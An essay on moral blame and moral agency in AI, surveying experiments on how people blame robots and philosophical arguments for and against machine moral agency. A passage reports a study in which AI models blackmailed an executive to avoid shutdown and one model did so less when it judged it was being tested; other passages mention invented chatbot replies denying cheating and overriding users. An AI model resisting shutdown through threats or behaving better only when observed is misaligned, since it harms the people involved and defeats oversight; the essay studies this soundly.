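Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, asked people online to compare thirteen characters, two at a time. Seven were living humans: a seven-week-old fetus, a five-month-old baby, a five-year-old girl, an adult woman, an adult man, a man in a persistent vegetative state, and the person answering the survey. The others were a frog, a family dog, a wild chimpanzee, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot (Harvard University, *What does it mean to have a mind*, 2007). The surveys covered 18 mental capacities, such as feeling pain or making plans, and six personal judgements, such as which character was more likeable.

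The ratings of the 18 capacities formed two groups. Characters that seemed able to feel pain also tended to seem capable of hunger, fear, joy and embarrassment, and the researchers called this group *experience*. The other group, *agency*, covered self-control, morality, memory, recognising emotions, planning, communication and thought. The table shows roughly how five of the characters scored on each.

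| Character | Agency | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | High | High |
| Five-year-old girl | Lower than an adult's | High |
| Baby | Low | High |
| Family dog | Lower than the robot's | Higher than the robot's |
| Sociable robot | Higher than the dog's or the baby's | Low |

The robot's rank comes from Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, who give the number of participants as 2,399.

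In *Two dimensions of mind perception*, Bower reports that people thought characters high in agency, such as the adults, deserved punishment for a misdeed, and that they most wanted to avoid harming characters high in experience, such as the girl. So ordinary people seem to distinguish beings that can do wrong from beings that can be wronged, much as philosophers distinguish moral agents from moral patients. The pattern also suggests that people would be more willing to punish or harm the robot than the dog.

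The survey's agency dimension includes morality as well as planning. Kurt Gray explains in *Multiple Dimensions Shape Our Perception Of Mind* that people who see agency in someone believe he can tell right from wrong, so it is unsurprising that they also think he deserves punishment. Theriault and Young (2014) compare agency in this sense to what we look for when we take Dennett's intentional stance, but a dog or a chess computer can have goals without any idea of right and wrong. The survey can't show whether people would blame something that plans well but understands nothing about morality.

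There may also be more than two dimensions. In four later studies, Kara Weisman and colleagues found three groups of capacities, which they call body, heart and mind (abstract reproduced in Bownds, 2017). Each group includes some experience and some agency. If they are right, someone who thinks a machine can remember and plan needn't also think it has self-control.

### A robot that withheld a prize

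Early experiments on blaming machines are now mainly of historical interest, because they used robots far simpler than today's AI systems. *Do people hold a humanoid robot morally accountable for the harm it causes?* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2012) describes the best-known one, in which 40 undergraduates each spent 15 minutes with a humanoid robot called Robovie. The students did a scavenger hunt for a $20 prize. Robovie then miscounted what they had found and told them they hadn't won.

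The researchers interviewed each student for 50 minutes afterwards. Some students had accused Robovie of lying or cheating, and 65% said it was at least partly to blame, according to the University of Washington's *Robots fighting wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield* (2012). They held it more accountable than a vending machine but less accountable than a person, as Live Science's *Humans Willing to Blame Robots for Causing Harm* reports.

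Forty students are a small sample, and "at least partly" could mean very little blame. Time also pointed out that human operators in another room were controlling the robot, so if anyone cheated the students, it was the researchers. The experiment therefore shows how the students saw Robovie after talking to it, but not what Robovie could understand.

Later researchers mostly used written stories instead of real robots, and Stuart and Kneer review several of these studies. Bertram Malle and colleagues found that roughly 60 to 70% of participants were comfortable blaming an artificial agent for breaking a moral norm. In one story, a runaway trolley is about to kill several people, and the agent can divert it so that it kills only one. People blamed robots more than humans for doing nothing, and humans more than robots for diverting the trolley. They blamed robots that looked human about as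 much as they blamed humans, which suggests that appearance affects blame even when the act is the same.

How much people blame a machine also depends on how independent they think it is, though the findings conflict. *Who is responsible* (Stedtler and Leventi, 2025) describes an experiment in which participants blamed a robot about as much as the surroundings when they thought the robot wasn't autonomous, and almost as much as a human when they thought it was. In another experiment, people gave more responsibility to partners that seemed to have less agency.

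### Did the robot know?

Stuart and Kneer tested whether people blame machines because they think machines have guilty states of mind. Their 513 American participants each read one of twelve versions of a story about Jarvis, who manages a company's potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was an employee, a company or "a robot equipped with artificial intelligence, which can make its own decisions". Jarvis either knew about the pollution or didn't. In some versions the season was dry and many people became ill, and in others heavy rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody did.

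They rated wrongness and blame from 1 to 7. They judged the act about equally wrong whether an employee, a company or a robot had done it. Whether Jarvis knew about the pollution mattered much more. After setting aside variation due to the other factors, it accounted for about 22% of the variation in blame, while the type of agent accounted for about 4%. In an earlier draft, Stuart and Kneer had predicted that people would blame the robot least. In most versions of the scenario, people did blame it slightly less than the employee or the company.

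The oddest result was that participants blamed the robot less when its fertiliser made people ill than when it did no harm. Stuart and Kneer suggest that when somebody has suffered, people look for a human to hold responsible and so play down the robot's part. This is plausible, but the evidence for the effect is weak. The difference was barely statistically significant when the robot knew about the pollution (p = 0.047) and not significant when it didn't (p = 0.078).

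Stuart and Kneer tested whether people meant "the robot knew" only as a figure of speech. They asked participants how far they agreed with four sentences: that Jarvis knew about the pollution, "knew" about it in quotation marks, had information about it, or was aware of it. If participants thought that robots only "know" things in quotation marks, they should have preferred the more cautious sentences for the robot. They didn't, and Stuart and Kneer conclude that people really do attribute knowledge to it.

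That conclusion is a little too strong, because participants had already learned from the story that Jarvis knew. Those who agreed with the sentence may simply have been recalling the story. The experiment does show that once people accept that a machine knew about a risk, they treat its knowledge much as they treat a person's. But it didn't test whether participants thought the robot understood that polluting the water was wrong.

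### Judging people by intentions and machines by results

César Hidalgo describes a different conclusion in Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines*. He and his team ran dozens of experiments in which thousands of Americans read about something that either a person or a machine had done. In one story an excavator accidentally dug up a grave, and in another a tsunami warning failed to reach a coastal town. Participants rated how harmful, intentional and morally wrong each event seemed.

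The team then built a statistical model to predict the ratings of wrongness from those of harm and intention. For people, wrongness depended on harm multiplied by intention, so a very harmful act didn't seem very wrong if it was an accident. For machines, it depended almost entirely on harm. Hidalgo concludes that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. This difference explains why his participants were harsher on machines when an accident injured somebody.

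Hidalgo's participants judged machines mainly by results, similar to how Piaget's younger children judged the boy with the large ink stain. That would make sense for a functional judgement, but the participants were rating *moral* wrongness, which can't be determined from results alone.

Hidalgo's rule doesn't fit Stuart and Kneer's robot, since people cared a great deal about what it knew and blamed it less when the outcome was worse. Some of the conflict may come from the stories participants read. Stuart and Kneer told participants that the robot made its own decisions and knew about the danger, while an excavator that hits a grave gives people no reason to think about its state of mind. If most of Hidalgo's machines seemed to have hardly any intentions, he could learn little from his model about whether intentions matter. Other studies of self-driving cars support Hidalgo, because people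 blamed the car more than a human driver, and the gap grew as the harm increased. So we can say that people often give too much weight to a machine's results, but not that they always ignore its apparent state of mind.

### From one machine to all of them

If one guest steals, we don't normally conclude that guests are thieves. Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025), in *The AI Double Standard*, tested whether people are as careful not to judge all machines by one. Some participants read about an office assistant, either a person or a chatbot, that deliberately downloaded malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind with its work. For comparison, others read about an assistant that downloaded ordinary software and did its job.

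Participants then rated how likely assistants of that kind were to behave immorally, on a 1-to-7 scale. For chatbot assistants, the average was 2.74 after the ordinary download and 3.93 after the malicious one. For human assistants, it was 2.67 and 3.49. The two increases weren't significantly different, so at this stage people were about equally unfair to both groups.

In a second experiment, researchers named the assistant Ezal and asked 684 people about all AIs and all humans. Ezal's misconduct still lowered people's opinion of AIs when Ezal was an AI, but no longer affected their opinion of humans when Ezal was human. The researchers suggest that we see more variety among ourselves than among machines.

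We need to know what two machines share before we judge one by the other's failure. If a fridge fails because of a design fault, other fridges of the same model probably have that fault too, and two chatbots that run on the same underlying model may also share faults. But a judgment about "all AIs" covers systems that have almost nothing in common with the one that misbehaved.

### Broken or badly behaved?

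In most of these experiments, researchers decided in advance what would count as bad behaviour. For *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior*, Banks (2025) instead asked 28 non-experts in interviews what they thought was bad about AI. She separates *functional badness*, which includes being broken, unreliable or out of date, from *moral badness*, which is breaking a moral norm.

She began with general questions, and only about a third of the participants brought up bad behaviour. When she asked about it directly, all but two gave an example. She then showed them seven invented conversations with a chatbot, each designed to break a different moral norm.

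| What the AI did | Called it bad, out of 28 |
|---|---|
| Told someone who had had a bad day that they might be a flop | 16 |
| Won three coin tosses in a row and denied cheating | 20 |
| Went over its user's head with military advice | 20 |
| Revealed that it used someone's chats for profit | 6 |
| Told someone to write a chaotic, illogical paper | 25 |
| Locked a worker out of leisure activities for 48 hours | 21 |
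| Recommended an imaginary hotel inside a volcano | 15 |

The most widely condemned behaviour was the AI's useless advice about writing a paper. Some participants said the AI must be broken or hacked, while others accused it of arguing or of ignoring the user, so the same reply was judged both functionally and morally. Complaints that the AI hadn't done its job came up in six of the seven conversations. Even when it insulted someone who was already feeling low, twelve comments were about its failure to give the encouragement the person had asked for.

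People also complained that the AI was rude, pushy or insincere. Banks suggests that people expect machines to be both useful and pleasant, and see a failure in either as bad behaviour. A missing answer can then look like a refusal. We easily make this mistake with something that writes in full sentences, because a person who doesn't answer us is usually ignoring us.

Such expectations can be prejudiced. Stedtler and Leventi cite a study in which men liked male robots that refused a morally questionable command but didn't like female robots that did the same. The refusals were alike, so the men were apparently reacting to the robots' gender.

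Banks's study was small. She analysed the interviews by herself, few conservatives agreed to take part, and she wrote the conversations with the help of ChatGPT 3.5, now a very old model, so we can't use her counts to estimate what the public thinks. But the interviews show how easily one person can move between calling a machine broken and calling it badly behaved. Many participants also blamed the programmers or the users, and some thought the users were silly to argue with a chatbot they could have closed.

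### Where the blame goes when the machine can't take it

Blaming a fridge does little harm if people still work out who should have serviced it. Blaming a machine matters more if someone has to pay. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors. Each judged two of four stories about harm involving an AI system: a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and the loss of a business's data. They divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that supplied the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself.

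Of the 190 participants who passed a check on both stories, 69 (36%) gave the AI some of the fault at least once. One gave it 65% of the fault for deleting important data without asking anybody. Another blamed it for deleting files but added that it could only do so if the company's settings allowed it. Participants also said how much agency and experience they saw in the AI systems they used. Their answers were almost unrelated to how much fault they gave the AI in the stories (correlations of 0.12 and 0.11, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). So seeing a mind in machines may explain less of the blame than the earlier studies suggest, although participants were thinking of their own chatbots and not the ones in the stories.

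The researchers then told everyone that the AI wasn't a legal person and couldn't bear any fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. Three participants who had first divided the fault for the leaked manuscript identically each handled the AI's 15% differently.

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, first time | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| One participant, second time | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
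| Another participant | 12 | 47 | 41 | – |
| The remaining participant | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

The participant who ended with 55% for the company moved the AI's whole 15% there. The one who chose 47% kept the other shares in the same proportion to each other. This means multiplying each of them by 100/(100 − *a*), where *a* is the AI's percentage of the fault, so the company's 40% becomes 40 × 100/85, or about 47%. The remaining participant cut the company's share and more than doubled the victim's.

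Nguyen and colleagues call it "blame leakage" when the AI's share of the fault goes to the victim or the user. In 71 of the 97 answers where participants had given the AI some fault (73%), the victim or user ended up with noticeably more than if the company had taken the AI's whole share. This measure also counts answers that increased everyone else's share in proportion, which isn't obviously unfair. By a stricter measure that allows for proportional increases, there was leakage in 26 of 95 answers (27%).

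The 27% is the more worrying figure, because the stories hadn't changed between the two answers, and learning that a computer can't be at fault doesn't make a victim more careless. But some participants may have changed their minds anyway, and the researchers had no control group that could blame the AI both times. Listing the AI beside three possible culprits may also have encouraged people to blame it. Nguyen and colleagues connect their result with Madeleine Elish's "moral crumple zone", in which the human operator nearest to a machine takes too much of the responsibility for its failure.

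In a final round, some participants learned a rule that changed how much the victim could recover once a party's share of the fault passed a certain point. Only 10 of their 258 answers crossed that point, compared with 3 of 131 among people who hadn't seen the rule. One participant raised the company's share from 10% to exactly 51%, the point that triggered the rule, and justified this by assuming a fact that wasn't in the story. People who do this may not notice that they chose the verdict before finding reasons for it.

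### Pigs in court and carts forfeited to God

Long before there were robots, people put animals on trial, though the animals couldn't understand the proceedings. In 1457 a court at Savigny, in Burgundy, tried a sow and her six piglets for killing a five-year-old boy. It sentenced the sow to hang but spared the piglets, which had blood on them, because nobody could prove they had joined in. The American scholar E. P. Evans collected many such cases in *The Criminal Prosecution and Capital Punishment of Animals* (1906). Church courts also ordered locusts, weevils and rats to leave the fields and cursed them if they stayed. The French lawyer Bartholomew Chassenée is supposed to have defended some rats by arguing that the local cats made it unsafe for them to come to court.

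Some medieval people saw the objection to holding a pig guilty of murder. The jurist Philippe de Beaumanoir wrote in about 1283 that punishing animals was a waste of justice, because they don't know good from evil and can't understand why they are suffering. So the care the court took over the piglets' guilt doesn't establish that medieval people in general thought a pig could commit murder.

The trials may have had other purposes. A public hearing showed a grieving family that their town took the child's death seriously, and it led to the killing of a dangerous animal. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey has suggested that trials helped people make sense of frightening events by bringing them under the law. The economist Peter Leeson argues that church courts tried vermin to strengthen people's belief in the church's power to punish, which made them more willing to pay tithes. These explanations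 can be true even if many in the crowd believed the sow was guilty, but they don't make the verdict correct. The town could have killed the sow because she was dangerous and mourned the boy in some other way.

English law had a similar practice for objects. If a cart, a horse or a falling tree killed somebody, a coroner's jury set its value, and the owner had to give it up or pay that sum to the Crown. The law called the object a *deodand*, from the Latin for "to be given to God", because the money was meant for pious uses. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that if a man climbed the wheel of a standing cart, fell off and died, only the wheel was a deodand, but if the cart was moving when it killed him, the owner lost the whole cart and its load.

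The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes saw rules like this as remnants of revenge, and compared them with the impulse to kick a door that has pinched one's finger. The distinction between a standing cart and a moving one fits his view, since moving things look more like agents. But by the 1840s juries were using deodands to make railway companies pay for accidents, which didn't require anyone to believe that the engine was guilty. After an accident near Reading in 1841 killed several passengers, a jury set a deodand of £1,000 on the engine and trucks.

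The deodand was a poor way to make owners careful. In principle, the payment depended on the object's value rather than on what the owner had done wrong, so a careful owner with an expensive engine could lose more than a careless one with a cheap cart. Parliament abolished deodands in 1846, the same year it allowed families to claim compensation when somebody's wrongful act caused a death.

### Errors to watch for

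Whether any AI system deserves blame is a separate question, but the following mistakes can distort our judgement of that and other things.

- **Blaming something because it talks.** Robovie's conversation made it seem more accountable than a vending machine to the students whom Kahn and colleagues interviewed. We can ask whether we would still feel wronged if the same result had appeared on a ticket.
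- **Treating knowledge of a risk as knowledge of right and wrong.** The participants in Stuart and Kneer's experiment blamed a robot more if it knew about the pollution. We also need to ask whether it could see why that was a reason to stop.
- **Reading guilt from the size of the harm.** Hidalgo's experiments suggest that we are especially likely to do this with machines. It helps to imagine the same act with a harmless ending.
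- **Condemning a whole kind for what one member did.** Manoli and colleagues found this for AIs in general. A shared design is a good reason to expect the same fault, and a shared label isn't.
- **Hearing a poor answer as disobedience.** Some of the people Banks interviewed thought a chatbot was arguing with them when it may only have been malfunctioning. We should look for a fault before we look for an attitude.
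- **Giving leftover blame to whoever remains.** Nguyen and colleagues saw fault move from an AI to its user or even its victim. Before we raise anyone's share, we should be able to name something that person did or failed to do.

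## Applying the conditions to AI systems

Suppose a family lets an AI agent run its kitchen. The agent's core is a *large language model*, a program that developers train on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Other software lets the agent order groceries, read the family's calendar and unlock the front door. The family has asked it to cut food waste. One afternoon it offers the leftover stew on a food-sharing app and lets a stranger in to collect it, although the calendar lists stew for that night's dinner.

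The family may well be angry with it. To decide whether their anger makes sense, we can ask the same questions we asked about the dog, the child and the guest. Did the agent act intentionally, and could it have had an obligation to leave the stew alone? The answers may differ between today's systems and future ones.

### Did it mean to give the stew away?

According to *Beyond Personhood* (Dai, 2024), a capable language model plausibly counts as an agent under List and Philip Pettit's definition, which is nearly identical to List's minimal one. The model's representations include its *weights*, the numbers that store what it learned in training, and its *activations*, the temporary values it computes while reading a prompt. Its goals come from the user's request and from further training that shapes its behaviour. It acts by producing text, which in the kitchen agent's case operates the door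 lock.

We could describe a thermostat in much the same way, so we also need to know whether the goals explain anything. If the food-sharing app is down, the agent may message the neighbours or suggest freezing the stew. If someone tells it the family is eating out, it may cancel tomorrow's vegetables. These actions have little in common except that each cuts waste, which is the kind of unity Bennett looks for in animals. Altehenger and Menges assume that many existing AI systems are intentional agents in this minimal sense. That seems reasonable for the kitchen agent, but less so for a chatbot that answers one question and stops.

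List proposes that we judge free will in machines by the same conditions we use for people: intentional agency, alternative possibilities and causal control. He says a system shouldn't be ruled out just because it is a mechanism, and quotes Dennett's remark that a person is an assemblage of about a hundred trillion mindless cells. He doesn't claim that any current system meets the conditions.

Randomness in a language model's output doesn't show that the model meets the condition of alternative possibilities. A language model gives every possible next piece of text a probability, and the software then usually picks one partly at random, which engineers call sampling, so the same prompt can lead to different actions. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, denies that this variation amounts to choice or authorship. Keshet is right, since a guest whose arm sometimes twitched at random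 wouldn't be any freer for it. But List's test is whether we best explain what a system did by treating it as choosing, and that doesn't depend on randomness.

### Can it recognise a moral reason and act on it?

The dog also acts intentionally, so the harder question is about obligation. Researchers can change a language model's circumstances one at a time to find out how well it responds to reasons, whereas we could only imagine doing this with the guest.

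Early tests mostly collected moral verdicts from AI systems. Dai describes one from 2023 in which researchers gave the model GPT-4 a questionnaire that psychologists use to measure people's moral development, and reported that it scored in the range of a graduate student. But the questions in a questionnaire already include what matters morally, which a system in a real kitchen would have to notice for itself.

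Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, dealt with this by comparing six leading models with ordinary people and professional philosophers on two sets of stories. They scored five skills:

- picking out the morally relevant facts;
- weighing them;
- saying what reasons they provide;
- reaching a coherent judgement;
- noticing when information is missing.

On standard stories, the models generally did better than the ordinary people. When the researchers buried the relevant facts among irrelevant ones, several models did significantly worse. This is a problem for the kitchen agent, because the family's dinner plan is one of hundreds of entries in a calendar. The agent might explain very well why taking someone's dinner is wrong and still not notice that it is doing so.

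Other researchers assess models' moral reasoning instead of their verdicts. *MoReBench* (Chiu and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 moral scenarios and more than 23,000 expert-written criteria for what good reasoning about them should include or avoid. Another 150 cases test whether a model can reason within five ethical theories. Models' scores on mathematics, coding and science didn't predict their scores on MoReBench, so we can't assume that a model that is good at those subjects also reasons well about morality. *Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, 2026) cites a later analysis of the same data by Zhu and Lazar that is more optimistic about the models.

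Language models can also give inconsistent moral advice. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave moral dilemmas to several language models and to groups of between 285 and 491 people. Most of the models leaned towards answering "no", so they tended to reverse their advice when the researchers reworded a question to make "no" mean the opposite course of action. People didn't show this bias. It probably came from the extra training that turns a language model into a chatbot, because versions without that training didn't show it in the same way.

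If the guest's willingness to take the stew depended on whether we asked "Will you take it?" or "Will you leave it?", we would doubt that he was responding to reasons at all. However, Cheung and colleagues used models from 2024, and Howells-Whitaker and Lazar say that the best recent models are more consistent across framings than a typical person. Both claims could be true, because the models and the tasks differ, but we can't assume that a new model will be consistent.

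*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a 2026 overview, raises another doubt by pointing out that a model can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives instead of one stable standpoint. A philosophy teacher can argue for utilitarianism one day and Kantianism the next and still have her own view on whether to return a wallet left on her desk, whereas a model's own view is less clear. The overview concludes that current models lack moral competence if this requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others.

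We learn more about a model's own priorities by giving it a task. For *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave 16 models control of a fictional company's email account. Each model could read in the emails that an executive was about to shut it down and was having an affair. In one version of the test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. Some models wrote that blackmail was unethical and then attempted it anyway.

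The researchers deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid the shutdown, so these numbers don't measure how often a model would do this in an ordinary office, and all these models are now old. But the test shows that a system, like a person, can recognise a moral reason and not act on it. Another version asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it said it was in a test. This raises the suspicion that the model behaved better when it thought it was being observed, like the dogs that left the sausages alone for longer while somebody was watching.

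A model's account of its reasons isn't decisive evidence either way. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar cite experiments showing that a model's written reasoning sometimes isn't what produced its answer. This also matters for Korsgaard's condition, the ability to step back from a desire. The kitchen agent can easily write a paragraph about whether cutting waste justifies giving away a family's dinner. But it can step back from its goal only if it has some access to that goal and the paragraph affects what it does.

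*Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) reviews research on the first of these requirements. Models trained to have particular tendencies could describe them when asked. In another experiment, a researcher inserted the internal pattern for a known concept into a model's activations and checked whether the model reported it. The model sometimes did, but very unreliably. So current systems have some of the abilities needed for reflection, but these are patchy.

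### Arguments for counting machines as moral agents

If a future system passed all these tests, some philosophers would say that it had met every condition for moral agency. In 2004 Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders set the bar much lower. Behdadi and Munthe (2020), in *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, explain that Floridi and Sanders start from the *level of abstraction*, meaning which features of a thing we attend to and which we ignore. If we look closely at the details of adult human beings, nothing else will seem to be a moral agent. If we look only at the general structure of what they do, machines may qualify:

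1. Something is an agent if it interacts with its surroundings, can change its state without an immediate outside cause, and can adapt how it does this in the light of experience.
2. An agent is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil.
3. Some machines are agents whose actions can do this.
4. Therefore, some machines are moral agents.

Floridi and Sanders use "autonomy" to mean the ability to change without an immediate outside cause, which is much less than most philosophers mean by it. They leave out beliefs and feelings because nobody can look directly into another mind, and we judge one another by what we can observe.

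The second premise is the weakest. The dog interacts, acts unprompted, learns and can leave a family hungry, so it would be a moral agent too. Floridi and Sanders can accept this because a moral agent in their sense doesn't have to be responsible. They say we can call a machine a source of evil without blaming it, and should respond by modifying, disconnecting or deleting it. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, see little point in describing this as holding the machine responsible, just as we don't hold a fly responsible by swatting it. Even if we accept Floridi and Sanders's whole argument, we still don't know whether the kitchen agent had an obligation.

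List and Pettit hold that we can hold an agent responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand and judge the options, and has the control it needs to choose between them. Consciousness is not one of these conditions. They think that organised groups such as companies can meet the conditions, although a company has no feelings of its own. List adds that electronic hardware is no barrier in principle, and concludes that an AI system could be a moral agent, even if no existing one is.

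The comparison with companies may show that a responsible agent needn't itself be conscious, but it doesn't show that there could be one with no conscious members, because a company's understanding of right and wrong comes from the conscious people who work there. Dai raises a different difficulty, about control. A system may judge one action better than another without being able to take it. This counts against holding a chatbot responsible if it can only give advice, but not against holding the kitchen agent responsible, since it could have left the stew where it was.

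Howells-Whitaker and Lazar build their case on the work of the American political philosopher John Rawls. For Rawls, a full member of society has two "moral powers". One is a sense of justice, and the other is a conception of the good, meaning some view of what would make one's life go well. They argue that something could have both without feeling anything. For the sense of justice, their argument goes roughly as follows:

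1. To have a sense of justice is to be able to understand fair terms of cooperation, apply them, and act from them instead of merely in accordance with them.
2. Understanding and applying the terms are cognitive abilities, which don't require feelings.
3. To act from the terms is to keep to them reliably, even when it would pay to break them.
4. A system without feelings could do this.
5. Therefore, a system without feelings could have a sense of justice.

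The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar defend it by asking why Rawls drew the distinction. He worried about people who cooperate only while it suits them. Such people are dangerous because they will stop cooperating, not because they lack a warm feeling.

But reliable behavior doesn't require respect. If the family locks the kitchen whenever the guest visits, he will leave their dinner alone even if he doesn't respect them at all. Among other mechanisms, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar suggest a monitor that blocks an AI system's forbidden actions before it carries them out, which seems much like a lock. They also describe how researchers can alter a model's activations to find out which of its premises led to a conclusion. This is better evidence because it might let researchers check whether a principle of fairness is really guiding what the model does.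 If we add to the third premise that such a principle must guide the system's actions, the argument becomes much stronger, and its standard comes close to the one Fischer and Ravizza set for human beings.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar don't think current AI systems have either of the two moral powers, or that later systems will acquire them unless somebody designs them to. One obstacle is that both powers belong to someone over a whole life, while a single run of a model may last only a few minutes. They think a system with both powers would be a person to whom we owed justice, and therefore also a moral patient, even if it could never feel pain.

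### Arguments against

Deborah Johnson, a philosopher of technology, argues that a computer's goals are never its own. Behdadi and Munthe set out her view, which we can put like this:

1. A moral agent acts because of its own beliefs, desires and intentions.
2. Whatever intentions we find in a computer system, its designers and users put them there.
3. Therefore, no computer system is a moral agent.

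The second premise has become harder to defend. Floridi and Sanders had already pointed out that large teams write software partly from components they didn't make, and that software can change with use. Today's developers train a language model instead of writing out its behaviour, and nobody in the family intended a stranger to have their dinner. In any case, the sheepdog's goal is its own even though it came from a shepherd. Johnson could reply that a dog has a mind for the goal to belong to. Her argument then depends on showing that computers have no mental states, and she can't show that from the history of their design.

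In a newer version of the argument, Keshet claims that responsibility requires an agent to own what it says and does as a commitment, and that a language model can't do this because a mapping from inputs to probabilities fully describes how it works. This doesn't follow, since a complete physical description of the guest wouldn't mention his greed either, and he is still greedy. But Keshet's point about commitment is a good one. Suppose the kitchen agent promises on Monday to leave the stew, and on Tuesday a fresh run of the same model has no record of the promise. It is hard to say who made the promise or who broke it. Engineers can give an agent a memory, but the agent would also have to treat the promises recorded there as binding.

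Himma argues that only something with an inner life can act, choose freely or know right from wrong, so a machine can be a moral agent only if it is conscious. Behdadi and Munthe report that he thinks a sophisticated enough machine could be conscious.

Behdadi and Munthe reply that we can understand these abilities as dispositions, or tendencies to respond in certain ways. The guest still believes that stealing is wrong while he is asleep. Himma could rightly answer that the guest is the kind of being that wakes up, but the argument is incomplete until somebody explains what the guest's experience adds to his belief.

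The philosopher Carissa Véliz offers an explanation. She compares algorithms to the zombies of philosophical thought experiments, which behave like people but feel nothing:

1. Nobody can understand why it is wrong to make others suffer without being able to feel.
2. AI systems can't feel.
3. A moral agent has to understand why this is wrong.
4. Therefore, AI systems aren't moral agents.

The first premise has some merit. A person learns what is bad about hunger partly by being hungry, while the kitchen agent has only read about it. But some wrongs needn't hurt anybody. A person can understand why it is wrong to break a secret promise to a dead friend without imagining how the friend would feel. So even if the premise is true of cruelty, it doesn't cover all of morality. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar add that valuing other people isn't the same as feeling warmly towards them, and that a system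 might value them by consistently giving weight to how their lives go. The psychopath also shows that feeling isn't enough, since he knows what hunger is like.

An AI system without feelings might learn to predict what people say about suffering without grasping why suffering matters. We don't know of any creature that understands morality and feels nothing, so we have no clear case to learn from. We also don't know whether AI systems have feelings, because researchers have no agreed test for consciousness in machines.

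Schmitz and Bryson avoid the topic of consciousness and ask what accountability is for. They are writing about government offices. A civil servant follows the rules partly because she doesn't want to lose her job, her reputation or her liberty. Those aversions last for life, and nobody can switch them off. She can also discuss the rules with her colleagues and the public. Their argument is roughly this:

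1. We hold agents accountable in order to maintain and improve society.
2. This works only on agents that have lasting aversions to penalties and can also understand and negotiate rules.
3. Animals can't negotiate rules, and an AI system's operators can remove its aversions or delete its memory at any time.
4. Therefore, we should hold only humans accountable.

The first premise is close to Schlick's view and has the same problem. A dying man with nothing left to lose may not care about any penalty, but he is still to blame if he takes the stew. The third premise might also become false if somebody built a system with aversions nobody could remove. Schmitz and Bryson reply that such a system still wouldn't belong in a government office. People keep one another in check because they have roughly equal power and similar motives, while developers can copy or alter a digital system almost instantly.

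Their argument is more convincing as advice about institutions than as an account of moral agency. They warn of an "ethics sink", in which people treat a machine as the responsible party and don't notice that nobody is accountable for what it did. An office that relies on the threat of dismissal shouldn't hand its decisions to a machine that can't care about losing its job.

Fenoglio disagrees with all these philosophers because he thinks no ability could make a system responsible. On his account, making a commitment means having a position in a practice where others can challenge what you say, penalise you and withdraw their trust. At present, people do all the challenging and answering when they deal with language models, and a more capable model wouldn't change that. He leaves open whether future institutions could give a machine such a position.

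A better test score doesn't give anyone an obligation to a particular family. A person who has just landed in a foreign country has no duties as a member of its parliament, however able she is. But a town could scold its fridges without making them responsible for anything, so the practice of holding something responsible isn't enough either. Before we gave a machine a position in which it had to answer to others, we would want to know whether it could understand them.

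### A character that somebody designed

Anthropic guides its model Claude with a long document, which it calls a constitution, describing the character and values it wants the model to have. If the kitchen agent ran on a model like this, it might seem that the company should get the credit if the agent behaved considerately and the blame if it behaved badly.

The obvious answer to this objection is that people don't choose their characters either. Behdadi and Munthe quote the philosopher Thomas Powers, who compares a child's DNA to hardware and software, and her upbringing to instructions from outside. If a machine's character can't be its own because it was designed, it seems that the guest's character can't be his own either. We think it is his own, so there must be something wrong with the objection.

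Someone who accepts the objection can reply that parents have nothing like a developer's control. They can't decide in advance what their daughter will value, or try out several versions of her and keep the one they like best. She has other influences, and at fifteen she may reject what her parents taught her. A developer who dislikes what a model has become can retrain it.

This reply only partly succeeds. Suppose two people have the same values and can question them equally well, but one had parents who planned every detail of her childhood. We wouldn't say that only the other is responsible for what she does. We hesitate to blame JoJo, the dictator's son, because his upbringing left him unable to see that torture is wrong, not because his father intended that result. So an agent's character can be its own even if someone else shaped it deliberately.

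Continuing control is more of a problem. If someone could rewrite the guest's values whenever he started to disagree, we would doubt that his opinions were his, even on days when nobody interfered. Many AI systems are in this position now. Their developers have good safety reasons for keeping that control, but as long as they keep it, they also keep much of the responsibility. Grodzinsky and colleagues, whom Behdadi and Munthe cite, think that designers would still be responsible for a program that had learned so much since its release that nobody could find the designers' original intentions in it. That could be true even if the program were responsible as well, since a parent and a teenager can both be to blame when the parent encourages the teenager to steal.

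### Asking which practices to adopt

Behdadi and Munthe conclude that we should stop asking whether machines are moral agents. They think people in the debate mean different things by "moral agent" and often don't really disagree. Even someone who thinks moral agency requires an inner life has to judge from behaviour who has one, so in practice she may treat a convincing machine just as her opponents do. Behdadi and Munthe would instead ask how far to include machines in the practices where we normally assume that everyone involved is a moral agent.

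The family could decide separately whether to ask the kitchen agent to explain what it did, whether to accept its word that it will check the calendar next time, and whether to let it make agreements with the neighbours. They might sensibly do the first and not the last. Each decision would depend on how useful the agent is, what harm it might do, and how dealing with it affects the way the family treat each other.

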